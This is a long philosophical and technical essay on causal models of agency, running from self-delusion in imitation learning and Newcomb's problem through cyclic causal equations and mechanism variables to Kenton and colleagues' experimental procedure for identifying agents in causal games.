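An artificial system can become overconfident by treating its own choices as evidence. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and experts with inside information open the correct box 90 per cent of the time. An imitation system trained on records of the experts' choices predicts what an expert would do and does that. It has no inside information, so it gives each box a probability of one half and picks at random. If it picks A and then treats that choice as if an expert had made it, it will be 90 per cent confident that the prize is in A, when the probability is still one half.

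Suppose that it conditions on its pick, which means updating on the pick as on any other piece of evidence:

P(prize in A | pick A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If it treats its pick as an intervention, it learns nothing about the prize:

P(prize in A | do(pick A)) = 0.5

The first answer is wrong because a coin flip determined the choice of A. If the coin had landed the other way, the same reasoning would have made the system 90 per cent confident in B. Over many rounds, the system would expect to win nine times in ten but would win half the time. The first answer would be right if the system had watched an expert pick A.

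The example adapts one by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) in *Shaking the foundations*. In theirs, the expert never errs, so conditioning makes the system certain of winning. They call this mistake a self-delusion and note that it also arises with experts who sometimes err. The cause is a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the choice and its outcome, which here is the location of the prize. If the system knew the location before choosing, conditioning and intervening would give the same prediction.

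#### When the mistake feeds on itself

In a longer test, Ortega and colleagues had a system imitate an expert at a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The system doesn't know which arm is best.

Losing on an arm should make the system less confident that the arm is the best one. In the correct calculation, a loss on arm 3 divides the odds that arm 3 is best, rather than arm 1, by three. But if the system also conditions on its own pull, it multiplies those odds by six, because an expert is six times more likely to pull arm 3 when arm 3 is best than when arm 1 is. The odds therefore double, and the system becomes more confident in arm 3 after losing on it.

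Ortega and colleagues published three runs of twenty pulls for each method. The system settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs when it conditioned on its own pulls. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms early on and came to favour the best arm in all three. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why the methods differed.

Language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can make the same mistake. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a model that names Maxwell as an author and then treats its own sentence as evidence that Maxwell is the author. The model's own sentences aren't evidence of things it can't observe, unlike the sentences in its training text, whose writers often knew those things.

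#### What later work found

According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the delusion is large when most of the evidence about the hidden factor comes from the expert's choices, and small when most of it comes from how the world responds. A system that soon finds out whether its choices worked can recover from it.

Ortega and colleagues proposed a remedy that requires an expert during training. The system makes its own choice, the expert then says what they would have chosen, and the system learns from that answer but continues from its own choice. They considered doing this from recorded demonstrations alone an open problem. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reports that several later methods still need to interact with an expert or a simulator. Other methods do not need to know the causal graph, but according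 to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), they typically make stronger statistical assumptions, such as that the hidden factor's influence is additive or limited in time.

Another approach is to train the system to detect when experts have information it lacks. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) tested this with the task of crossing a map that contained a lake with an unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model was given its location only half the time. The model trained on pairs of expert routes that avoided the same patch. If seeing one route would help the model predict the other, the experts must have information the model lacks. When the patch was hidden, this method rejected every route across the lake and kept only the routes around it.

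Treating one's choices as interventions doesn't prevent every mistake about causes. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) defines an agent's actions as interventions, yet in its model an agent can keep a false causal theory forever if the results of its actions always happen to fit the theory.

The prize example also shows what justifies treating a choice as an intervention. Something caused the coin to land as it did, and so caused the system's pick, but that cause had nothing to do with where the prize was. If an engineer had wired the coin-tossing device to a sensor in the boxes so that it usually picked the right one, a system that knew this would be correct to take its own pick as evidence of where the prize was. So a choice can have causes and the cut can still be harmless, as long as those causes are independent of whatever else affects the outcome.

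### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, this independence seems to fail. Ruth faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1 million or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both. Suppose the predictor is right about 90 per cent of the people who make each choice.

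| How Ruth calculates | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on her choice | 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 | 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 |
| Intervening on her choice | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

In the second row, q is the probability that the million is in the box. The money is already there or not, so q is the same for both options, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever q is. Evidential decision theory uses the calculation in the first row, and causal decision theory uses the one in the second.

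Ruth's choice can't affect the prediction, so the predictor's success suggests a common cause. In the graph, her disposition C affects both the prediction P and her choice B (C → P and C → B). An intervention on B deletes the arrow from C to B. Causal decision theorists think this is right because it keeps Ruth from trying to influence a prediction she can no longer affect. Their opponents point out that people who calculate this way mostly leave with $1,000.

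#### Meek and Glymour's condition

Glymour and Meek (1994) argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of this debate is misplaced. Both sides can use the same rule, maximising expected utility using conditional probabilities. They differ over whether Ruth should condition on the event of her taking one box or on an intervention that brings that event about. Stern (2019) explains in *Decision and Intervention* that, on Glymour and Meek's view, the rule gives Ruth the causal advice if she represents herself as intervening and the evidential advice if she doesn't.

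Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, requires an intervention to be causally independent of the other causes of the variable it sets. So Ruth can regard her choice as an intervention only if something independent of her disposition C determines that choice.

Stern argues that in some versions of the problem she should think that she can't intervene, and that in others she should be unsure. Being unsure turns out to favour the evidential advice heavily. Let r be her probability that she is intervening, whichever option she takes, and suppose the predictor's 90 per cent record holds only for choices that aren't interventions. By Meek and Glymour's rule, the advantage of taking one box is then:

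(1 − r) × $800,000 − $1,000

This is positive unless r is above 0.99875, so Ruth should take both boxes only if she is almost certain that her choice is independent of the disposition the predictor relied on.

#### Causal advice without interventions

Schwarz makes three objections to this approach in a blog post, *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*.

His first point is that there may be no intervention available. Perhaps C completely determines Ruth's choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because it can't observe C clearly. Ruth still has to choose, just as a robot would if its program determined what it did.

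Even if interventions are possible, they may be the wrong thing to consider. Random electrical fluctuations in Ruth's muscles might sometimes make her reach for one box or both regardless of her disposition. These would count as interventions, but she would not control them.

The third objection is that an intervention can be evidence for something it doesn't cause. Suppose Ruth gives equal probability to two hypotheses. A certain intervention and a good outcome each have a chance of 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. Neither hypothesis says that the intervention affects the outcome. But if the intervention occurs, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of the good outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If Ruth chose the intervention for this reason, she would be choosing it merely because it was a good sign,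 which causal decision theory tells people not to do.

To avoid this, Stern proposed calculating each option's expected utility under each causal hypothesis, then weighting the results by the hypotheses' current probabilities. Schwarz points out that this makes interventions unnecessary in Newcomb's problem. The two hypotheses are that the million is in the box and that it isn't. Under either one, taking both boxes gives Ruth $1,000 more, whether or not her choice is an intervention.

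If Schwarz is right, causal decision theory doesn't need to treat choices as uncaused. The chooser only has to hold fixed whatever her choice can't affect. Removing the arrows into her choice in a causal diagram is one way to do this, and often the simplest, but it isn't evidence about what causes her choice.

### Spohn's models with a decision inside them

Spohn used to think that Ruth should take both boxes. In his later "reflexive" models, the agent's state of being decided has its own node, separate from the action it causes. This leads him to recommend taking only one box.

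Spohn introduces the idea with a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it is hard to see how you could honestly intend to. Spohn's answer is to make the decision before midnight, in a way that excludes reconsidering it. This decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

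He treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Write B* for Ruth's being decided, B for what she takes and P for the prediction. Everything depends on which graph is right:

- *X → P and X → B* → B.* Some earlier factor X influences both the prediction and her decision. She should take both boxes.
- *B* → P and B* → B.* Her being decided is itself what the predictor picked up on. She should be decided on taking one box, and then take it.

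Spohn compares this with two stories about smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, someone who has the desire gains nothing by not smoking. If the desire itself causes cancer, it is better not to have the desire.

When Spohn removes B* from the second graph to get back to an ordinary decision model, he adds an arrow from B to P, which he calls a "shadow arrow". It only records that B and P had a common cause, though it looks like backward causation because Ruth takes the box after the prediction.

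The argument works if Ruth had already decided before the predictor acted. Spohn admits this is the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, because she may never have heard of the boxes until she stood in front of them. He suggests that she was committed all along by being rational, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered it. But even in his preferred graph, an intervention on B alone leaves the prediction unchanged. If Ruth could still change her mind at the last moment, she would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. Spohn rules this out by defining "decided" so strictly that she can't reconsider.

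Her action therefore has a cause in his graph, but the point of choice moves back to her decision, which has no causes in the graph. One could go back further and intervene on her whole decision rule.

### Whether deliberation rules out predicting oneself

Reflexive models include probabilities for the agent's own actions, which Spohn's first principle appeared to forbid. He now agrees that people can predict themselves. For example, someone can be confident in the morning that she will brush her teeth that night. The harder case is a choice the person is making now. Isaac Levi argued that "deliberation crowds out prediction", so Ruth can't have probabilities for how she will vote while she is deliberating about it. James Joyce and Alan Hájek disagree.

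One argument for Levi's view concerns betting. Philosophers often measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the bets they would accept on it. Suppose a friend offers to pay Ruth £10 if she votes for the motion, and she must pay the friend £1 if she doesn't. She can accept the bet and then vote for the motion. Her accepting shows what she is willing to do for £10, but it doesn't show how likely she thought she was to do it before the offer. This may mean only that betting is a bad way to measure such probabilities. Ruth may still have had a probability in mind, just as a small drop of water had a temperature before the thermometer warmed it.

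Joyce accepts that a person's beliefs about her own choices are special because they can help make themselves true. He therefore thinks that, while she is deliberating, these beliefs need not match the evidence she had beforehand. This is close to Ismael's point about decisions, and it is compatible with Ruth's having beliefs about her own choices.

Spohn now holds that these probabilities exist, but that a reflexive model still determines which option is best without them. This is true of Newcomb's problem on the causal calculation, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever q is, but it isn't true in general. Suppose a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time hides a prize in whichever of two boxes it expects Ruth *not* to open. If she thinks she is 80 per cent likely to open A, the probability that the prize is in A is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. She can't affect where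 the prize is, so according to causal decision theory she should open B. But if she then becomes almost sure that she will open B, the probability for A rises to nearly 0.9, and she should open A instead. Her estimate of where the prize is depends on what she expects to do. Spohn could tell her to estimate it in some other way, but she would then be ignoring relevant evidence.

The weaker principle, that a person seldom needs probabilities for her own options, is easier to defend than Levi's, but it gives less support to the claim that her choice is uncaused from her own perspective. Spohn derived that claim from the premise that she has no probabilities for her acts. If Ruth can have such probabilities while she deliberates, she can also have probabilities for her vote given its causes. For example, she can think that the leaflet has made her likely to vote for the motion and still ask whether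 she should.

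## How causal graphs represent an agent that depends on itself

In the graph of Ruth's vote, no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Yet Ruth seems to depend on herself in at least two ways. What she is like today depends on what she was like yesterday, and she votes as she does because of what her vote will bring about. Both seem to call for a loop in the graph.

### Three equations

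The shortest loop is a self-loop, which puts a variable on both sides of its own equation. What follows depends on the equation:

- *A = not A*, where A is 0 or 1. If A is 0 it has to be 1, and if it is 1 it has to be 0, so it has no value.
- *A = A*. Every value satisfies this, so the equation doesn't settle which one A has.
- *A = 0.5A + e*, where e is a number that comes from outside. Subtracting 0.5A from both sides gives 0.5A = e, so A = 2e. If e is 3, A is 6.

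The last equation has the same solution as A = 2e, which doesn't have A on its right-hand side. This is true even though the last equation looks most like self-causation, since A is 6 partly because A is 6.

Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, build this point into their definitions. They draw an arrow from a variable to itself only if its equation can't be rewritten without that variable on the right-hand side. A = 0.5A + e has no self-loop because it is equivalent to A = 2e. They prove that a variable has a self-loop exactly when its own equation fails to give it a single value once all the other variables are fixed. In a linear model, this happens only if the variable's coefficient in its own equation is 1, as in A = A. A self-loop in these graphs therefore doesn't represent a variable that determines its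 own value.

When a variable's own equation doesn't settle its value, other equations may. Bongers and colleagues give the example of a market, to which we can add numbers. Demand is 10 − P and supply is 2 + P, where P is the price, and the price equation is P = P + (demand − supply). The price equation holds at any price as long as demand equals supply, and the other two equations make them equal only when P is 4. Suppose a government then fixes demand at 6 and supply at 4. The price equation becomes P = P + 2, which has no solution. Interventions on a graph without loops never leave the equations without a solution.

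### Unrolling a loop in time

Imagine a tank that loses half its water every day and then receives 3 litres. If it starts empty, its level after each refill is 3 litres, then 4.5, then 5.25, then 5.625, and so on towards 6. The equation for this process is:

Aₜ₊₁ = 0.5Aₜ + 3

The graph is now a chain, A₀ → A₁ → A₂ → A₃, in which every arrow runs from an earlier level to a later one. Tuesday's level helps to cause Wednesday's, and the two are separate events, like the earlier and later parts of Lewis's howling loudspeaker. The equation A = 0.5A + 3 describes only the level at which the tank stops changing. The two days' levels are then equal, but they are still separate events.

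The other two equations also describe ordinary processes when we unroll them. A = not A alternates between 0 and 1 forever, like an electric bell whose hammer breaks the circuit that pulls it. A = A stays at whatever value it started with, like the position of a switch nobody touches. A = A has many solutions because it doesn't specify the starting value.

Bongers and colleagues say that the processes behind feedback systems such as markets have no cycles over time. Cycles appear when a modeller approximates the process or describes only its resting point. In the market, the price rises while demand exceeds supply, so today's price depends on yesterday's price and yesterday's shortage. With demand fixed at 6 and supply at 4, the price keeps rising, so the equation for a resting point has no solution.

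However, the unrolled process may not lead to the solution. The equation A = −2A + 3 has the single solution A = 1, but if we start at 0 and keep substituting, we get 3, −3, 9, −15 and so on, with the swings growing each time. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a cyclic model has a well-behaved solution although step-by-step iteration diverges. A process that moved only a tenth of the way to the new value at each step would go from 0 to 0.3 to 0.51 and eventually settle at 1. The equation therefore doesn't show which process took place, or whether any did. To replace a loop with a chain of causes, we need the actual history. Ruth has one, since her character at thirty came from her character at twenty-nine and what happened to her that year.

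### Acting on a model of the consequences

Unrolling doesn't help with the other loop. Let V be whether Ruth votes for the motion and M whether it passes. Her vote affects the result, so there is an arrow from V to M. Even if she votes for the motion because that will help it pass, an arrow from M back to V would be wrong, because the result comes after the vote. It would also be wrong whenever the motion failed. Ruth would have had the same reason for her vote, but the motion's passing couldn't have caused it, because the motion never passed.

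What influences her vote is her model of the consequences, which she has before she votes. Suppose she values the motion's passing at 10 and the annoyance of a neighbour who opposes it at 1. Let k(1) be the chance she gives the motion if she votes for it, and k(0) the chance if she doesn't. Then she votes for it if:

10 × (k(1) − k(0)) > 1

Write K for this model of hers and F for the way the result actually depends on her vote. The graph is K → V → M, with another arrow from F to M. Consider three versions of the meeting:

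- Ruth expects a close vote, with k(1) = 0.9 and k(0) = 0.2. The left side is 7, so she raises her arm.
- The chair announces beforehand that the library will get its money whatever the members decide. Now k(1) and k(0) are both 1, the left side is 0, and she keeps her arm down.
- The chair decides the same thing but tells nobody. F has changed and K hasn't, so she raises her arm for nothing.

The announcement adds an arrow from F to K. The vote then depends on how the world works, through what Ruth has learned about it, but still not on the result. No path leads from V or M back to V.

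A compact way to write this structure is (A → B) → A, where the arrows stand for functions, not causes. A → B is a model that takes an action and gives an outcome, and the whole expression describes something that takes such a model and gives an action. The first A stands for the options Ruth considers, including the ones she rejects, and the last A stands for what she does, so the expression isn't circular even though A appears at both ends.

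A model can also include a forecast of the agent's own choice. In the case of the predictor who hides a prize, expecting to open one box gave Ruth a reason to open the other, so the equation for her choice is again A = not A. Read as a process over time, the equation just describes someone who keeps changing her mind.

### Mechanism variables

F is an example of a mechanism variable, a variable that stands for how another variable depends on its causes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives every ordinary variable in a graph its own mechanism variable. The mechanism variable for M, written here as M-rule, might have the value "passes if most members vote for it" or "passes whatever happens". The mechanism variable for V, V-rule, is Ruth's decision rule, which specifies what she does for each thing she might observe.

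The graph now has four arrows:

- V → M
- V-rule → V
- M-rule → M
- M-rule → V-rule

The last arrow is there because Ruth would adopt a different rule if the result depended differently on her vote. It replaces the path through her model, K, which this graph leaves out, so we have to assume that she has some way of finding out how the result depends on her vote.

An agent's decision rule can respond to how the world works, but a single act can't respond to a change she has no chance to learn about. Suppose she plays a gambling machine whose left arm pays out 70 per cent of the time and right arm 30 per cent. After several hundred rounds, she has settled on the left arm. If the owner permanently swaps the two arms' payouts, she will eventually prefer the right one. If the owner instead rigs one round so that the left arm pays nothing, she will still pull the left arm in that round, because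 the reward comes after the pull. Kenton and colleagues distinguish an intervention on a mechanism, which lasts through every round so that a learner can adapt to it, from an intervention on an ordinary variable, which affects one round after the learning is over.

They also use two rounds on such a machine to show where an arrow between mechanisms comes from. In round 1, the payout mechanism affects the reward, which affects the player's decision rule in round 2. If we leave out the pull and the reward of round 1, a direct arrow remains from the payout mechanism to the later rule. If we then merge the two rounds' payout mechanisms into one node and the two decision rules into another, we get a single arrow from the payout mechanism to the decision rule, which is shorthand for learning over time.

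The player's rule in round 1 influences her rule in round 2, since it determines which arm she tries and so what she learns. Once the two rules share a node, that influence would be a self-loop, which Kenton and colleagues never allow. Leaving it out doesn't matter if she would end up with the same rule wherever she started. But a player who loses her first three pulls on the better arm may never try it again. Her final rule then depends on how she began, just as the value of A in A = A depends on where it starts, and the merged graph cannot show this.

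### Rules that depend on each other

Suppose Ruth and her friend Omar vote at the same moment. Neither vote causes the other, so there is no arrow between the votes. But each friend's decision rule may depend on the other's, which gives a cycle between the two mechanism variables. Kenton and colleagues allow cycles there, though not among ordinary variables, and they relate the solutions to the equilibria of a game. An equilibrium is a combination of rules in which nobody would do better by changing only his or her own. Depending on what people want, there may be:

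- *No equilibrium.* Omar wants to vote as Ruth does, and Ruth wants to vote differently from Omar. Whatever they do, one of them would rather have done the opposite.
- *One.* The friends are giving money to the library, and each thinks it best to give £30 plus half of what the other gives. Only £60 each satisfies both.
- *Several.* Each wants to vote as the other does. Both voting for the motion is an equilibrium, and so is both voting against it.

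These correspond to the three equations. The number of equilibria also depends on which rules the modeller allows. If Ruth and Omar may decide by tossing coins, the game in which she wants to differ from him gains an equilibrium in which each votes for the motion half the time.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), each solution for the mechanism variables yields one ordinary causal model without cycles. The friends who want to agree therefore have at least two such models, and in one of them both vote for the motion. The graph doesn't determine which model is correct. Dadgostari and Nazemi include in the game a rule for selecting an equilibrium, and count changing that rule as a separate kind of intervention. Kenton and colleagues mostly set the problem aside by assuming that there is exactly one solution. Even a single agent may have two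 equally good decision rules, so *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) lets several rules count as possible responses to the same circumstances.

Two people's rules can form a cycle without creating each other at the same instant. If the friends meet every month, Ruth's rule in March can affect Omar's in April, and his can affect hers in May. If they have never voted together, each relies on a model of the other.

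### Decision theories and the place of intervention

Causal decision theory treats an agent's act as an intervention. If a causal graph also contains her decision rule, she could instead suppose that she intervenes on the rule. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this distinction to compare decision theories. In its model of Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule, which also produces her act. Intervening on the act still favours taking both boxes, but intervening on the rule changes the act and the prediction together, so taking one box is better.

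Two further problems show finer differences between the theories. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, Ruth can see into both boxes. The predictor, which is right 99 per cent of the time, has put the million in one of them if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box on seeing it full. In the twin version of the prisoner's dilemma, Ruth and an opponent who runs on the same program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

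| Theory | What the agent supposes | Newcomb | Transparent | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Conditions on her act and on what she sees | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Causal | Intervenes on her act, given what she sees | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateless causal | Intervenes on her rule, ignoring what she sees | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Intervenes on her rule wherever it operates, ignoring what she sees | One box | One box | Cooperate |

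In the transparent problem, someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million rarely sees it, and averages $11,000. Someone whose rule is to leave the thousand whenever the million is there averages $990,010. To get the higher average, Ruth has to choose between rules instead of acts. She also has to compare the rules as if she had not yet looked, which MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness. If she takes into account that the box is full before comparing them, the million is there under every rule, and she will again want both boxes.

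Theories that intervene on the same node can still disagree about what the intervention changes. In the twin problem, the last two theories in the table both intervene on the rule. On the ordinary physical view, changing the rule in Ruth's head leaves the twin's rule as it was. Functional decision theory treats this as a change in what the shared program does everywhere, so the twin changes too. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to discover such "logical" effects by experiment. The physical effects of a rule are easier to study, because an experimenter could assign rules to people at random and see what happens.

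A loop reappears if the prediction depends on the act. Suppose the predictor is meant to fill the box if and only if Ruth will take one box, and her rule is to take one box if and only if the box is empty. No prediction can then be correct, because a correct one would require the box to be full if and only if it is empty (A = not A). MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by making accurate predictions depend on her rule instead. Before deciding whether to fill the box, the predictor can work out what Ruth would do if she saw it full, and she can then look and act.

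### Whether any node is the agent

Ruth's vote is a poor candidate for the agent, because it is over within seconds and she continues to exist afterwards. Her decision rule is a better candidate, since it lasts through many acts, responds to how the world works and produces what she does. Jørgensen and colleagues call a mechanism variable an agent if it responds rationally to some measure of how good the outcomes are. They offer this definition as a starting point for formal work and don't claim that it covers everything philosophers mean by agency.

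Taken literally, it can count one person as several agents. If Ruth votes on a library motion and then on a parking motion, the graph has two decision variables with a rule for each, so she would be two agents. Their method for treating a group of agents as a single one might let her count as one. Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem because an agent in their games is a label that groups decision variables with the outcomes they serve, rather than a node. All of an agent's decision rules together make up its policy.

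The label fits a persisting person better. When the chair's announcement leads Ruth to keep her arm down, V-rule takes a new value, and we say that she has changed her mind, not that somebody else has replaced her. Ruth is not the variable itself either, because a variable describes one way in which a thing can differ, as temperature does for a kitchen. The twin also shows that an agent is distinct from her rule, since two agents can have the same rule.

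A rule, considered as a list of what to do in each situation, also does not move anyone's arm. Ruth's having the rule does make a difference at noon, and having it is a state of hers, much like her desire and her intention. A supporter of the standard causal theory can simply add this state to the list of mental causes.

Moving the intervention from the act to the rule doesn't reveal an agent outside the graph either. If Ruth compares rules and adopts one, her comparison is a process in her, with causes such as her upbringing and the books she has read. A modeller could add a variable for this process too, and whichever variable came first would be exogenous, as her desire was in D → I → A.

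## Defining an agent by how its policy responds to consequences

Ruth's decision rule changed when the chair announced that the library would get its money whatever the members decided. *Discovering Agents*, a 2023 journal article by Kenton and colleagues, bases its definition of an agent on this kind of change. It proposes that an agent is anything that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Having no cause in the model can't be what makes Ruth an agent, because some variable always comes first in a causal graph.

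The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that reasons move an agent's behaviour. A firm, for example, sets the price it expects to bring in the most profit. If it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would set a different one. Kenton and colleagues contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock isn't an agent, because it would have been the same size even if the pipe had been wider.

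The definition concerns what a policy responds to and leaves open whether the agent causes its actions. Chisholm thought that the agent himself causes the first event in an action, and Davidson found that idea obscure, but they could both agree that Ruth would have kept her arm down if her vote had made no difference. Since the definition doesn't require agents to cause their actions, it doesn't start a regress of causings. It also doesn't require origination, so Ruth may satisfy it even if she owes her values and her habit of weighing consequences entirely to her upbringing.

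In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who turns on his sprinkler because water makes the grass green. "The consequences drive the behaviour," they write, and call this backwards causality. As with Ruth's vote, though, he responds to how the result depends on his action, not to the result itself.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) is the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

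A mouse that chooses right can find the cheese by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. The two choices are therefore worth:

- Right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

So the mouse should go right. If someone changes the chance that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, the values swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left.

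The ice matters too. Write p for the chance that the mouse ends up where it chose and q for the chance that the cheese is on the right. Then going right is better than going left by:

(2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

If the floor became so slippery that p fell to 0.25, the mouse would do best to aim away from the cheese. If p were 0.25 and q were 0.1, right would be the better choice again.

Setting q to 0.6 doesn't change the mouse's decision rule, because going right is still better, by 0.55 to 0.45. An experimenter who tried only this change might wrongly conclude that the mouse didn't care where the cheese was. The rule depends on the cheese's location if *some* change in that location would alter the rule.

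A second mouse might run right every time, out of habit. As long as q stays at 0.9, it finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time, like the first. The two behave differently only after someone moves the cheese permanently and gives both enough trials to discover the change.

In the graph of the first mouse, D → X → U, each variable has a mechanism variable: the mouse's decision rule for D, the iciness for X and the cheese's placement for U. Arrows run from the iciness and the cheese's placement to the decision rule.

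The arrow from the decision rule to the decision can't distinguish agents from anything else, even though it seems to show the mouse causing its own action. Every ordinary variable in such a graph has an arrow from its own mechanism. For example, one runs from the iciness to the mouse's position, and a graph of the rock would have one to the rock's size. An agent is identified by the arrows into its decision rule, which in the mouse's case come from the world around it.

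### Finding decisions by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure, which requires that the experimenter can measure and set every variable, including the mechanisms. To measure a decision rule, the experimenter has to observe many rounds (strictly speaking, infinitely many) after learning has settled.

1. *Draw the arrows.* Pick two variables, hold all the others fixed and vary the first. If the second ever responds, draw an arrow to it. Then do the same for every other pair. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule but not the ice, so the placing of the cheese gets an arrow to the rule and none to the iciness.
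2. *Find out what matters for its own sake.* Take an arrow between two mechanisms and cut off the effects of the variable that the first mechanism governs. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, so the arrow from the iciness fails this test. The mouse cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph, so the arrow from the placing of the cheese passes.
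3. *Find out whether the response is for the sake of an effect.* Now cut off the effects of the variable whose mechanism responds. If the mouse slides to a random square whatever it chooses, it has no reason to adjust its choice to the cheese. The response disappears, so the arrow passes this test as well.
4. *Label the variables.* Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both tests terminal. It runs from the mechanism of a utility, something an agent values for itself, to the mechanism of a decision. Here the cheese is the utility and going left or right is the decision.
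5. *Group them into agents.* Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

When the experimenter cuts off an effect, the mouse will keep behaving as before unless it can detect the change.

Kenton and colleagues also apply the procedure to a simple chain of causes with no agent in it. An example would be rain raising a river, which then floods a town. Rain would raise the river by the same amount whatever floods did to the town, so no arrows run between the mechanisms, and the procedure finds no decisions.

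Many methods in machine learning assume that all mechanisms are independent in this way. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, altitude affects temperature the same way in every country, however mountainous. If their definition is right, the assumption fails wherever there are agents, because an agent's decision rule changes with the mechanisms that matter to it.

### What the theorem assumes

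Kenton and colleagues prove that if a system really is a game, with agents who make decisions and have utilities, and it meets five assumptions, the procedure recovers the correct graph of the game. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. *Each agent forms one cluster.* Draw a line from every decision to the things that its maker values and that it can affect. Each connected cluster of lines must be exactly one agent, with at least one decision and one utility.
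2. *Agents choose the best rules.* After any change to the mechanisms, every agent adopts the rules that maximise its expected utility in every situation it might face, given what the others do. This implies that it can find out about the change.
3. *Agents don't switch for no reason.* When two rules are equally good, the agent always picks between them in the same order of preference.
4. *Only decisions respond for the sake of effects.* The ice doesn't become more slippery in order to keep the mouse from the cheese.
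5. *The experimenter can impose any mechanism.* This includes any fixed rule that gives a variable's value from its direct causes.

The proof uses the fifth assumption to set up a decisive experiment. The experimenter would stop the mouse from slipping and always put the cheese on the right, then always on the left. By the second assumption, the mouse goes right and then left, so its rule responds to the cheese. If its choice stops affecting anything, all its rules are equally good, and by the third assumption it doesn't switch between them. The first assumption guarantees that every decision has some utility that an experimenter can use in this way, and the fourth prevents anything else from being counted as a decision.

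These are strong conditions. The theorem also applies to systems that already contain decisions, and guarantees only that the procedure will find them. It doesn't establish that everything that responds to consequences is an agent. Kenton and colleagues add that the procedure can find a decision under weaker conditions, though it may then also report decisions that aren't there. Under these conditions, the graph still has to include the decision's goal, or a step towards it, that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter also has to be able to change how that goal or step works, in a way that alters the best policy and that the agent can respond to.

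Unlike the one-line definition, the second assumption requires the response to serve a goal. This matters for Davidson's climber, whose grip loosens because the thought of being rid of his companion unnerves him. If the companion had been hanging safely from a bolt, letting go would have gained the climber nothing, so he wouldn't have had the thought and his hand would have stayed closed. His grip therefore responds to what letting go would achieve, and it could pass both of the procedure's tests.

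But suppose that gripping *tighter* would have got rid of the companion. The thought would have been just as unnerving, so the climber's grip would still have loosened, whereas someone acting on the wish to be rid of him would have gripped tighter. The slip depends on the consequences, but not in a way that serves the climber's wish. To exclude the slip, the definition needs the assumption that agents choose the best rules, or some weaker condition of the same kind.

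### An actor and its critic

The procedure is more useful for systems where the agent is less obvious. In actor-critic learning, a way of training software by reward, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts the reward each action will bring. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the action A affects the state of the world S, which determines the reward R. The critic's output Q lists the predicted reward for each action.

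The actor's utility is Y, the predicted reward for the action it chose, rather than the actual reward R. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is correct.

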